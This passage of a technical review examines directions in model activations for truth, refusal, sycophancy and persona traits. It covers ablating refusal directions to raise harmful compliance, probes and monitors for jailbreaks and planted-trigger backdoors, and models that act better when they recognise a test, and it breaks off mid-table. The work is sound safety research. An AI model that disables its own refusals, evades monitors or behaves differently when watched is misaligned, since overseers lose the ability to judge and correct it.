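Ying and colleagues next tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with verified answers. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered the model at layer 15 along each of 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, and measured how the difference between the two log-probabilities changed.

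Most of the domain-specific directions helped, with an average change of +0.05, while the general direction hurt, with an average change of −0.07. When the model was already very confident in the correct answer, these changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. When it favored the wrong answer, steering had almost no effect. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

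These effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. Because the effects are so small, it would be useful to compare them with the effects of random directions of the same length.

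The test also favored the factual directions because all the questions were factual. The sycophancy direction hurt even more than the general one, which had to cover sycophancy too. So the experiment shows that the general direction is a poor control for factual answers, but not whether it would reduce sycophantic lies.

A general probe can exist even if the model has no general representation of truth. Suppose that true and false factual statements differ only along a direction u, and honest and sycophantic replies only along a perpendicular direction v. A probe along u + v will classify both correctly, although the two domains have no direction in common. Moving the activation by α along this combined direction shifts it by only 0.71α along u and also by 0.71α along v, which may do harm. Ying and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their result. If they are right, the success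 of a probe trained on all domains is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems.

### Why detection and control come apart

A probe needs a coordinate that differs between true and false statements, but steering needs one that later layers respond to. In the earlier two-number example, the averages differed by (3, 4), but the best probe was (3, 0.25) because the variances were 1 and 16. Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying such a probe by the covariance of the activations gives a multiple of the difference in means, which here is (1 × 3, 16 × 0.25) = (3, 4). The probe is a filter for reading the signal, and the difference in means is the change that the signal makes to the activations, so someone who wants to imitate the signal should add the difference in means rather than the probe.

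A direction may also reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered several models along directions that detected hallucinations (made-up false statements), but this corrected no hallucinations. The paper suggests that these directions detect a by-product of the process that commits the model to an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction detected hallucination perfectly, but changing the behavior took a different one, a refusal direction that scored only about 0.7 as a detector. For output format, however, a single direction both detected the format and changed it.

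Steering also can't supply a missing fact, although it can make a model express more doubt. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but only 2 to 5 points more often on questions they had answered wrongly and confidently. Steering rarely corrected an answer, even when the model had answered the same question correctly in another attempt.

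This may be why steering works much better on judgments than on answers. Saying whether someone else's statement is true takes a single word, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering switched this word in almost all cases for every model except Qwen. Effects on answers tend to be smaller, though not always negligible. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2-7B from one extreme to the other along a direction for correctness changed its results on held-out questions by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction.

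The better detector is not always worse at steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference in means in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, logistic regression detected better and the difference in means steered better, as in most earlier work. For sycophancy, it was the other way round, which they attribute partly to the data.

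### Layers, tasks and instructions

Poulis and colleagues looked for other limits on truth directions in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their statements ranged from single facts to counting problems ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five) and arithmetic with one, two or three operations. No single layer was best for reading truth in every task. In Llama-3.1-8B, truth became readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for counting and arithmetic.

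How well a probe transferred depended more on the difficulty of the task than on its topic. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on factual statements at layer 25, but did much worse on two-step arithmetic. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five. When probes were tested on the same task they were trained on, most of the drop in score came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check whether each is in the country, but with three it has to count.

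It's hard to say whether this is a limit on truth directions or on the model. Poulis and colleagues labeled statements by whether they were correct and did not examine the models' answers. If a small model can't compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) before its next word, there is no result for a probe to find. The transfer from two cities to five is a better test, because a score of 0.82 means the model had computed at least some of the answer, which the simpler probe missed.

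Instructions also changed the direction. The researchers presented each statement either alone or between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the probes from these two formats were almost perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B. Differently worded questions gave very similar probes. The questions also made the arithmetic probes transfer to facts even better, with scores of 0.96 to 1.0 for one- and two-step arithmetic.

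One control experiment suggests that the word "Answer" may have caused the change. Without it, the probes stayed close to those for the bare statements, even though the question was still there. At "Answer:", the model is about to output yes or no, so a probe there may partly detect that output. A probe at the end of a bare statement, where there is nothing to answer, is more likely to detect whether the model represents the statement as true.

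### Comparing truth with refusal

Truth directions are sufficient to change a model's judgments of simple statements, but the evidence that they can change its own answers is much weaker. Subtracting a direction can make a model call true statements false, which is some evidence of necessity. Bürger and colleagues and Ying and colleagues removed truth directions entirely, but to see what probes could still detect rather than how the model would behave. The evidence of necessity is much stronger for refusal, which ablating one direction nearly eliminates.

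It is doubtful that a truth direction is specific to truth, because the direction for probable text worked well too. Truthfulness also overlaps with refusal, since ablating the refusal direction lowers TruthfulQA scores. A truth direction is not unique as a detector, because Ying and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each detect truth across domains.

There is still a good case that a general truth direction exists. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* points out that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. In a toy model, the network first memorized individual facts and then learned to separate true from false along a line. According to Ying and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues,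 found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

That last result could still come from adding up many specific directions. The result with number comparisons in Marks and Tegmark's experiment is harder to explain this way. Their direction came only from statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so it couldn't have been fitted to anything specific to Spanish. Yet in the 70B model, subtracting it made true translations look as false as those that really were false. The direction for probable text had only about a quarter of this effect, so plausibility can't explain most of it. But the two directions did equally well at making false translations look true, and in the 13B model the number direction did worse than the one for probable text. The best evidence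 for a general truth direction that affects behavior therefore comes from one large model judging simple statements.

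## Effects of model size, further training and written reasoning

In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the direction from number comparisons worked much better in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion one. Larger models might depend more on a single direction than smaller ones, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. For refusal, there are more models to compare, including versions of the same model from different points in its training.

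### Model size

Wollschläger and colleagues compared concept cones for refusal, regions in which every direction controls refusal, in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. As a cone's dimension grew, its weakest directions lost effectiveness more slowly in the larger models, so they conclude that larger models seem to support higher-dimensional cones. They suggest that larger models may have room for more perpendicular directions because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

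The researchers didn't test this explanation, and space alone can't be the limit, because even the small model has room for 1,536 perpendicular directions and the cones have only a handful of dimensions. Width could still matter by reducing interference. Two random directions in a model of width d typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, which is 0.026 in the small model and 0.014 in the large one, so a change along one direction would disturb the other about half as much in the large model. The 14B model also differs in other ways. The researchers scored each direction with a judge that rates how much an answer would help with the harmful request, and a more capable model may get a higher score with an equally imperfect direction because it writes more useful answers.

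A higher-dimensional cone doesn't mean that any one direction has less control. Wang and colleagues studied steering dimensionality and found that one direction was enough for safety refusals in both a 3B and an 8B model. Arditi and colleagues' results cover a wider range of model sizes. Without a system prompt, ablating the direction produced harmful answers about as often in the 72B Qwen model as in the 7B one. In Llama-2, the rate was lower at 13B than at 7B but did not fall further at 70B.

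Side effects show no clear trend with model size either. In the Qwen 2.5 models, from smallest to largest, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.6, 3.0, 4.4 and 7.5 points. Ablating the optimized directions lowered them by 2.5 to 3.1 points. The difference in means may capture more besides refusal as models grow, but only the 14B model stands out, and the earlier-generation 72B Qwen model that Arditi and colleagues tested lost only 1.4 points.

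That 72B model is the largest in any of these refusal experiments, and the largest model with a measured cone has 14 billion parameters. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 22 times as many parameters as the 72B model, and it has several residual streams. Neither result gives much basis for predicting what experiments on the DeepSeek model would show.

### When the direction appears in training

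Developers pretrain a model on a large body of text to produce the base model. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It often continues with training on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. The OLMo models are useful for tracing how a direction develops over training because their developers publish many checkpoints.

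In an exploratory report for the online forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace studied harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They computed these directions at layer 15 as the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The forum automatically rejected the report under its rule against text that a language model has written or edited, so its details deserve some caution, though the researchers have released their code and directions for others to check.

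These directions worked almost perfectly as detectors from the start of pretraining, when the model had learned nothing. A network with random parameters still gives different words different activations, so a probe can succeed by detecting differences in vocabulary. Rewording the test requests to avoid words from the original data lowered the early scores from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores on the reworded requests recovered gradually as training continued.

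Steering showed more clearly when the directions became useful. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the final model's activations. The earliest directions made its text incoherent or, when scaled down, had no reliable effect on refusal. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest effects of the expected kind, and directions from post-training had much stronger ones. Strong positive steering could make the model refuse nearly everything, but negative steering lowered refusal only modestly from the starting rate of about 32%.

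The jump after post-training is hard to interpret. A post-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages reflects the model's decision to refuse as well as the harmfulness of the request. This added refusal signal may have made the directions stronger even if the model represented harm the same way as before. Another possible reason for the jump is that directions from post-training checkpoints come from models very similar to the one being steered.

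Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined refusal directions in five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The base model refused little, and ablating its difference-in-means direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, and ablation lowered that rate. Ablation lowered the rate substantially more at the three later checkpoints, even though the direction hardly changed. The later training stages seem to have made refusal depend more on a direction that already existed. The stages differed in both data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

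*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested whether a direction from one model works in another. It used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version, and Tülu 3 SFT, which other developers made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning. Before any intervention, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests, Instruct refused 98% and Tülu 3 SFT refused 99%. All three refused at most 1% of harmless requests.

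| Model steered | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 SFT | 79% | 100% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |
| Instruct | Tülu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction could induce refusal in the Tülu model but couldn't remove it. A little geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose later layers read refusal along a direction r', and an older direction r has a cosine similarity of c with it. Adding αr raises the coordinate along r' by cα. Ablating r from a refusal signal of size s that lies along r' leaves

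s(1 − c²)

along r'. If c is 0.3, addition has 30% of its full effect, while ablation removes only 9% of the signal. An outdated direction can therefore remain sufficient for refusal, given a large enough push, after it has stopped being necessary.

Surprisingly, ablating the Tülu model's own direction removed only a fifth of its refusals, but nearly two thirds of those in Meta's model. Rotation can't explain this, since a model's own direction should work best on that model. Something else must sustain refusal in the Tülu model, which matches what Labunets found in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. Ablation seems to remove nearly all refusals only after further post-training, although Meta did not build its Instruct model from the Tülu one.

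Truth directions transfer from base to post-trained models much better than refusal directions do. On six sets of statements, a direction from the base Llama model changed the Instruct model's true-or-false judgments about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Pretraining seems to determine how the model represents truth, while post-training creates most of the behavior that a refusal direction controls. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which base models refused some harmful requests and directions from chat models also worked on base models.

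### Why training might produce one direction

Labunets proposes an explanation based on the way refusals begin. Training on example answers raises the probability of each next token in the example. For the first token of a refusal, this pushes the last layer's activation by an amount proportional to

w_r − Σ p_k w_k

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score the desired token, and the second term is the average of the scoring vectors for all tokens, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities p_k. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", w_r is the same every time, so the pushes all point in roughly the same direction.

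To measure how concentrated such changes are, Labunets uses the stable rank. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix of changes and the others follow in order, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 when the changes lie along a single line and higher when they are spread over several directions. For the table that lists the first token of each refusal, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all the refusals start with "I" and 4 if they are divided equally among four first tokens. In OLMo 2 1B, the activations for harmful requests, measured relative to the average for harmless requests, had stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

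In a controlled test, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and ablating the difference-in-means direction reduced their refusal less.

This may explain why a single direction controls refusal more strongly than sycophancy, which has no stock opening. But the evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and first tokens are only part of the explanation. In the middle layers, where ablation works best, the changes produced by refusal training overlapped only partly with the model's existing refusal geometry.

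### Changes during safety fine-tuning

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked at what safety training changes in a model that already refuses ordinary harmful requests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks as well, which cut the average harmfulness score of its answers to them from 0.65 to 0.05. They then approximated each layer's activations after training as a linear function of those before,

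x_after ≈ Wx + b

and decomposed W − I, where I leaves every activation unchanged, into perpendicular components ranked by size. If the three largest singular values were 3, 1 and 1 and the rest were negligible, the first component would account for 9/11, or 82%, of the squared total.

The number of dimensions that change during training can depend on the training method, even when the goal is the same. With supervised fine-tuning, one component was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers. The number needed then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. With preference training, it kept rising through the last layer. The researchers suggest that preference data leads to more varied outputs.

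In the later layers, the largest component accurately predicted whether the model would refuse. The smaller ones tended to respond to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional scenario or an instruction to play a role. Pan and colleagues found that some of these smaller components strengthen or weaken the largest. Several signals therefore seem to contribute to one decision, as in the earlier account of refusal's many directions.

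The components had almost no cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction, yet the best of the first 100 at each layer was nearly as accurate. But choosing the best of 100 makes high accuracy more likely. The method also captures only what this extra training changed, so the refusal mechanism the model already had could be essential to its behavior and still not appear in W − I.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

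Many users fine-tune open-weight models for purposes unrelated to safety, and this often weakens refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) considers three ways this could happen. The refusal directions may rotate, or they may stay in place while the activations for harmful requests move away from them. Or those activations may bunch together along a few unstable directions or near the edge of the refusal region, where a small further change would push them out of it. The two-number example from the start can illustrate the second possibility. Harmful requests there had an average coordinate of 6.4. If fine-tuning lowered it to 3, a model that refuses above 4 would stop refusing them even though r hadn't moved.

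To measure the rotation of a whole cone, *RefusalGuard* compares the spaces that its directions span before and after training:

Drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_*

B₀ and B_t each hold k perpendicular unit directions, and the last symbol is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The result is 0 if the two spaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. When k = 1, it is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions.

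Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked how the refusal direction rotated in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models during ten training passes through a mixture of reasoning problems and general conversation. It drifted steadily in all three, with the largest change after the first pass. The drift was strong near the output layers in every model, but strongest in the middle layers in Qwen2.

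To test whether drift makes models less safe, Du and colleagues penalized changes in the activations' coordinates along the original refusal direction during fine-tuning. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting performance on the intended tasks. A stronger one preserved more safety but reduced the benefit of the fine-tuning. The researchers take this as strong evidence that drift is a cause of the loss of safety. But the penalty acts directly on the coordinates, so it may preserve refusal by keeping harmful requests' coordinates at their usual values, and reduce drift only as a side effect.

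*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that rotation is the main problem. The cosine similarity between the new refusal direction and the original one ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.71 to 0.98 in those of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The similarity was only weakly related to how much the models had deteriorated on a combined score of four measures, and some had deteriorated considerably although their directions had barely moved.

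By the earlier formula, ablating the original direction would remove only 3% of a refusal signal along the new direction if the similarity between the two is 0.18, about half if it is 0.71, and 96% if it is 0.98. The original direction would therefore still work well on some fine-tuned models and be nearly useless on others. This calculation assumes that a fine-tuned model uses only its new direction, which nobody has established. Ablating both directions in the same fine-tuned models would test this directly.

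The representation of harm seems more stable than refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 40 fine-tuning runs. Probes fitted before fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every run, including the 22 in which refusal weakened. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken refusal mostly by disrupting the link between recognizing harm and deciding to refuse.

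### Transfer across languages

Safety training relies heavily on English, so refusal in other languages might be weaker or use different directions. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. They used the resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, to test Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models.

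Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all the languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had about the same effect. In three models from different families, ablating any of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in almost every language. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's compliance to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance fell from 58% to 28%.

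The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, which explains why they transfer but not why models are less safe in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety differs because harmful and harmless requests form less distinct clusters outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is higher when activations lie closer to their own cluster and farther from the other. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

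| | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 82.9% |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

English has the best separation and the lowest compliance. But Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the highest compliance, so the separation score can't fully explain compliance. Even distinct clusters may both lie on the side of the threshold where the model complies.

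Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few resources for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore tested Qwen2.5-14B in three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance to at least 90% in all four languages, nearly matching the effect of ablating the English direction. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance to only 6% in English and 44% in Belarusian.

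Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language. This is fair for Bashkir but a little too strong for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which is 63% of the possible increase. Tests within Bashkir and Tajik provide little evidence, because the model already refused so few requests in those languages.

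Adding the English direction, which raises the coordinate, lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The coordinate therefore still controls refusal at least partly in these languages, but harmful requests evidently don't raise it enough by themselves. This would also explain why directions extracted from these languages work poorly. If the model answers almost every harmful request, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages contains little information about refusal.

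### Written reasoning as a second mediator

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The model reads this text back as it continues, so anything that changes the text can also change the answer. The refusal coordinate computed at the end of the request can then act through two routes:

```
request ───> refusal coordinate ───> answer
   │                 │                  ↑
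   │                 ↓                  │
   └───────> written reasoning ─────────┘
```

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these routes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered it away from refusal with a difference-in-means direction. In some runs they kept the reasoning from the unsteered model, and in others the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. They also gave the unsteered model the reasoning it had written under steering. The table shows how often the model complied.

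| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0% | 48% |
| With steering | 39% | 94% |

These are the four quantities needed for a mediation analysis, with steering as the cause and the written reasoning as the mediator. The total effect is 94 percentage points. The natural direct effect, with the reasoning held at its original wording, is 39 points. The natural indirect effect, from changing only the reasoning in the unsteered model, is 48 points, or 51% of the total. The total indirect effect, from changing the reasoning while the model is steered, is 94 − 39 = 55 points, or 59%. By either definition, more than half of the effect passes through the written reasoning.

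The two shares are close because steering and text interact little. Their separate effects add up to 87 points, and only 7 more require both. With 100 requests, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The shares are also approximate, because the researchers tested steering at different layers and reported the highest rates, which may come from different layers.

In another condition, Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning, and steering then produced 70% compliance. They infer that the original reasoning had counteracted the steering and rebuilt the refusal signal. This is plausible, since 70% is far above 39%. But they don't include the unsteered model without reasoning in the comparison. If removing the reasoning by itself makes the model more likely to comply, part of the increase isn't due to steering.

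The text may also affect the answer through the same refusal direction rather than a separate mechanism. Sentences about why a request is unethical might raise the refusal coordinate at later tokens. The answer would then depend on one direction throughout, with the text carrying its value from one stage to the next. To test this, one could give the unsteered model its original reasoning and hold the coordinate at a harmless value only while the model reads the text and answers.

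Ordinary chat models have a short version of the same loop, because the first words of an answer influence the rest. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction while the model wrote its whole answer, so the near-total effects they measured also include the direction's influence through the words already written. The 94% figure is the closest equivalent for the reasoning model, and it is similarly high. The 39% figure shows how much weaker a direction can look when an experimenter blocks its influence through the text.

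Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to stress ethical objections and that the steered reasoning left them out. They did not test whether these objections caused the refusals. All their results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. They point out that the same experiment can't be run on proprietary models because companies don't release those models' unaltered reasoning.

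### What would show a trend

Cone dimension, cosine similarity, stable rank and the share that passes through written text can't be combined into a single trend, because each can change while the others stay the same. The nearest thing to a common measure comes from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), which computes a new refusal direction at every checkpoint and then measures

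ΔRefusal = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation) / (refusal rate before)

For the three Llama-3.1-8B models above, the formula gives 0.19 for the base model, 0.20 for Tülu 3 SFT and 0.99 for Instruct. The base model's value means little because it reflects a drop of only four refusals, from 21 to 17. The formula also relies on ablation, which sets the coordinate to zero, and zero may be a more natural value in one model than in another.

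Patching the coordinate both ways between matched requests would avoid this problem and give the sufficient and necessary shares for each model. Researchers would need to use the same requests for every model, compute a new direction for each one, and include only models that refuse reliably. For reasoning models, they would also need to report the shares with the reasoning text fixed and with it rewritten. They could use the Qwen 2.5 family to study the effect of size and the OLMo checkpoints to study the effect of training.

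If both shares fell steadily with model size in several model families, refusal would depend less on any one direction in larger models. But if the cones gained dimensions while the shares stayed the same, larger models would only have more directions that adjust the same control.

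## Using single directions to monitor and steer models

A direction can be useful to a developer even if it carries only part of a behavior. The model already computes its activations, so reading the coordinate along a direction takes one extra dot product, a few thousand multiplications in a model that performs billions for every token. Developers can monitor the coordinate while people use the model, or change it to alter the replies. They can also use it to check training data and to test before release how the model acts when an internal signal is missing.

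### Watching a coordinate during use

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when one coordinate crosses a threshold. *Latent Guard*, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built, works on much the same principle. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) instead reads the refusal direction at several layers. For each prompt, it records the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction at each layer, then asks how unusual this list of numbers is. A standard measure for this is the Mahalanobis distance,

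D = √((c − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (c − m))

where c is the list for the new prompt, m is the average list and S is the covariance matrix. On test prompts, the median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and ordinary harmful requests, and 7.1 for one family of jailbreaks. Such a monitor doesn't need a description of the jailbreak, only of normal prompts, but it will miss any attack that leaves the similarities looking normal.

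The coordinate can be useful for monitoring even if it causes nothing. Suppose the average coordinate is 3 higher for sycophantic replies than for honest ones, and the coordinates within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A random sycophantic reply will then have a higher coordinate than a random honest one about 98% of the time, whether the coordinate carries all of the effect on the reply, 30% of it, or none. But changing the coordinate to prevent sycophancy can remove only the part of the effect that passes through it, and may disturb other behavior that depends on it.

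*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared monitoring and steering using the same representation of harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The monitor caught every attacked harmful prompt without a false alarm. The best steering settings restored 71 to 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40 to 50% of harmless requests.

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behavior is rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are correct. That is too many false alarms to block requests automatically, but a second check that uses more compute would have to examine only about 1% of the traffic. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a 2025 project that reused models' internals to reduce the compute needed for monitoring. It also lists a 2024 project in which simple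 probes detected when models with a hidden trigger were about to behave dangerously, although the models had acted safely in training. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so it is unclear how well the probes would work on a problem that nobody planted.

A monitor can also look better than it is if researchers test it on the cases they built it from. A real signal should hold up with more data, but when Aamir and Bin Adil tested their sycophancy direction this way, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as they increased the number of cases from 52 to 355.

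### Steering during use

Activation addition shifts every input by the same amount, including inputs that needed no correction. Capping changes the activation only when its coordinate leaves a chosen range. To keep the coordinate along r from falling below τ, one computes

x' = x + max(0, τ − r·x) r

With τ = 3, an activation with coordinate 2 moves up by 1, and one with coordinate 5 stays the same. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, demonstrate this method in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, monitoring for drift away from the model's usual assistant persona and capping the activations. Capping should have fewer side effects than adding a constant vector if activations on most ordinary inputs already fall within the allowed range.

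Anthropic planned to use steering in a commercial product in 2026. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective at certain tasks through methods such as rewritten prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that the safeguards applied to frontier model development and that Anthropic would not have told users when they were active. After strong objections, Anthropic replaced them within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model.

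The objections were to the secrecy, and the episode provides no evidence on whether steering would have worked. It does point to a practical drawback, which is that users can't tell a steered answer from the model's best attempt, though they can see a refusal or a switch to another model.

### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's character along with its skills. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, to track and limit such changes. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe how to extract one. Researchers ask a model the same questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it. They average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then take the difference between the means of the two sets of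 responses. This difference, not scaled to length one, is the persona vector v. According to *VSPO* (2026), which applies steering during reinforcement learning, researchers have used persona vectors to monitor shifts in personality and to intervene on them during or after training. To monitor a shift, developers can give the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and compare the coordinates of their activations along v.

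The same idea can be used to screen training data before any training takes place. For each question in the dataset, developers can run the original model on the dataset's response and on the response it would have written itself, and compute

score = v·(a_data − a_own) / ‖v‖

where a_data and a_own are the average activations over the two responses. A high score means that the dataset's response shows more of the trait than the model's own response would, so training on it is likely to strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own response matters because some questions invite flattery from any model. The score can only find traits that someone thought to extract, however.

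In preventative steering, developers add the vector for the trait they want to prevent, such as sycophancy, during fine-tuning and stop adding it when training ends. Suppose the model's sycophancy coordinate starts at 1, and fitting a dataset full of flattery requires a coordinate of 5. Without steering, training changes the parameters until they produce 5. If developers add 3 during training, the parameters only have to produce 2, and the coordinate stays at 2 after they stop.

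Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models that they fine-tuned on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait scores after fine-tuning with the strongest steering, and how often the models gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests after fine-tuning with and without that steering.

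| Model | Training data | Trait score with steering | Harmful answers without steering | Harmful answers with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
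| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly limited the traits. It worked best on sycophancy in Llama and hardly worked on hallucination in the same model. It had little effect on general ability. As the researchers varied the steering strength, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points for any model and trait.

Steering affected refusal much more than hallucination, although the vector was supposed to represent hallucination. Tang and colleagues think that training on the hallucination data eroded refusal, and that steering largely counteracted this. Steering may have reduced how much the parameters had to change to fit the data, leaving more of the original refusal behavior in place. Training with a random vector of the same length would show whether the effect depends on the hallucination vector in particular.

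The improvement also depends on the test. The Qwen models fine-tuned on hallucinations still complied with roughly 25 to 43% of the unsafe requests in XSTest at steering strengths where they gave almost no harmful answers on HarmBench. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance on XSTest from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only the trait and MMLU would have missed these differences. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

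### Auditing a model before release

Developers test models in staged situations, such as one where the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers can't rule this out just by reading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often shows awareness of being evaluated but doesn't always put it into words.

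For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers tried to suppress that awareness by steering. Some vectors were sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from contrasting descriptions, such as an AI undergoing testing and an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers steered against each vector in turn and counted how often the model took misaligned actions.

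| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
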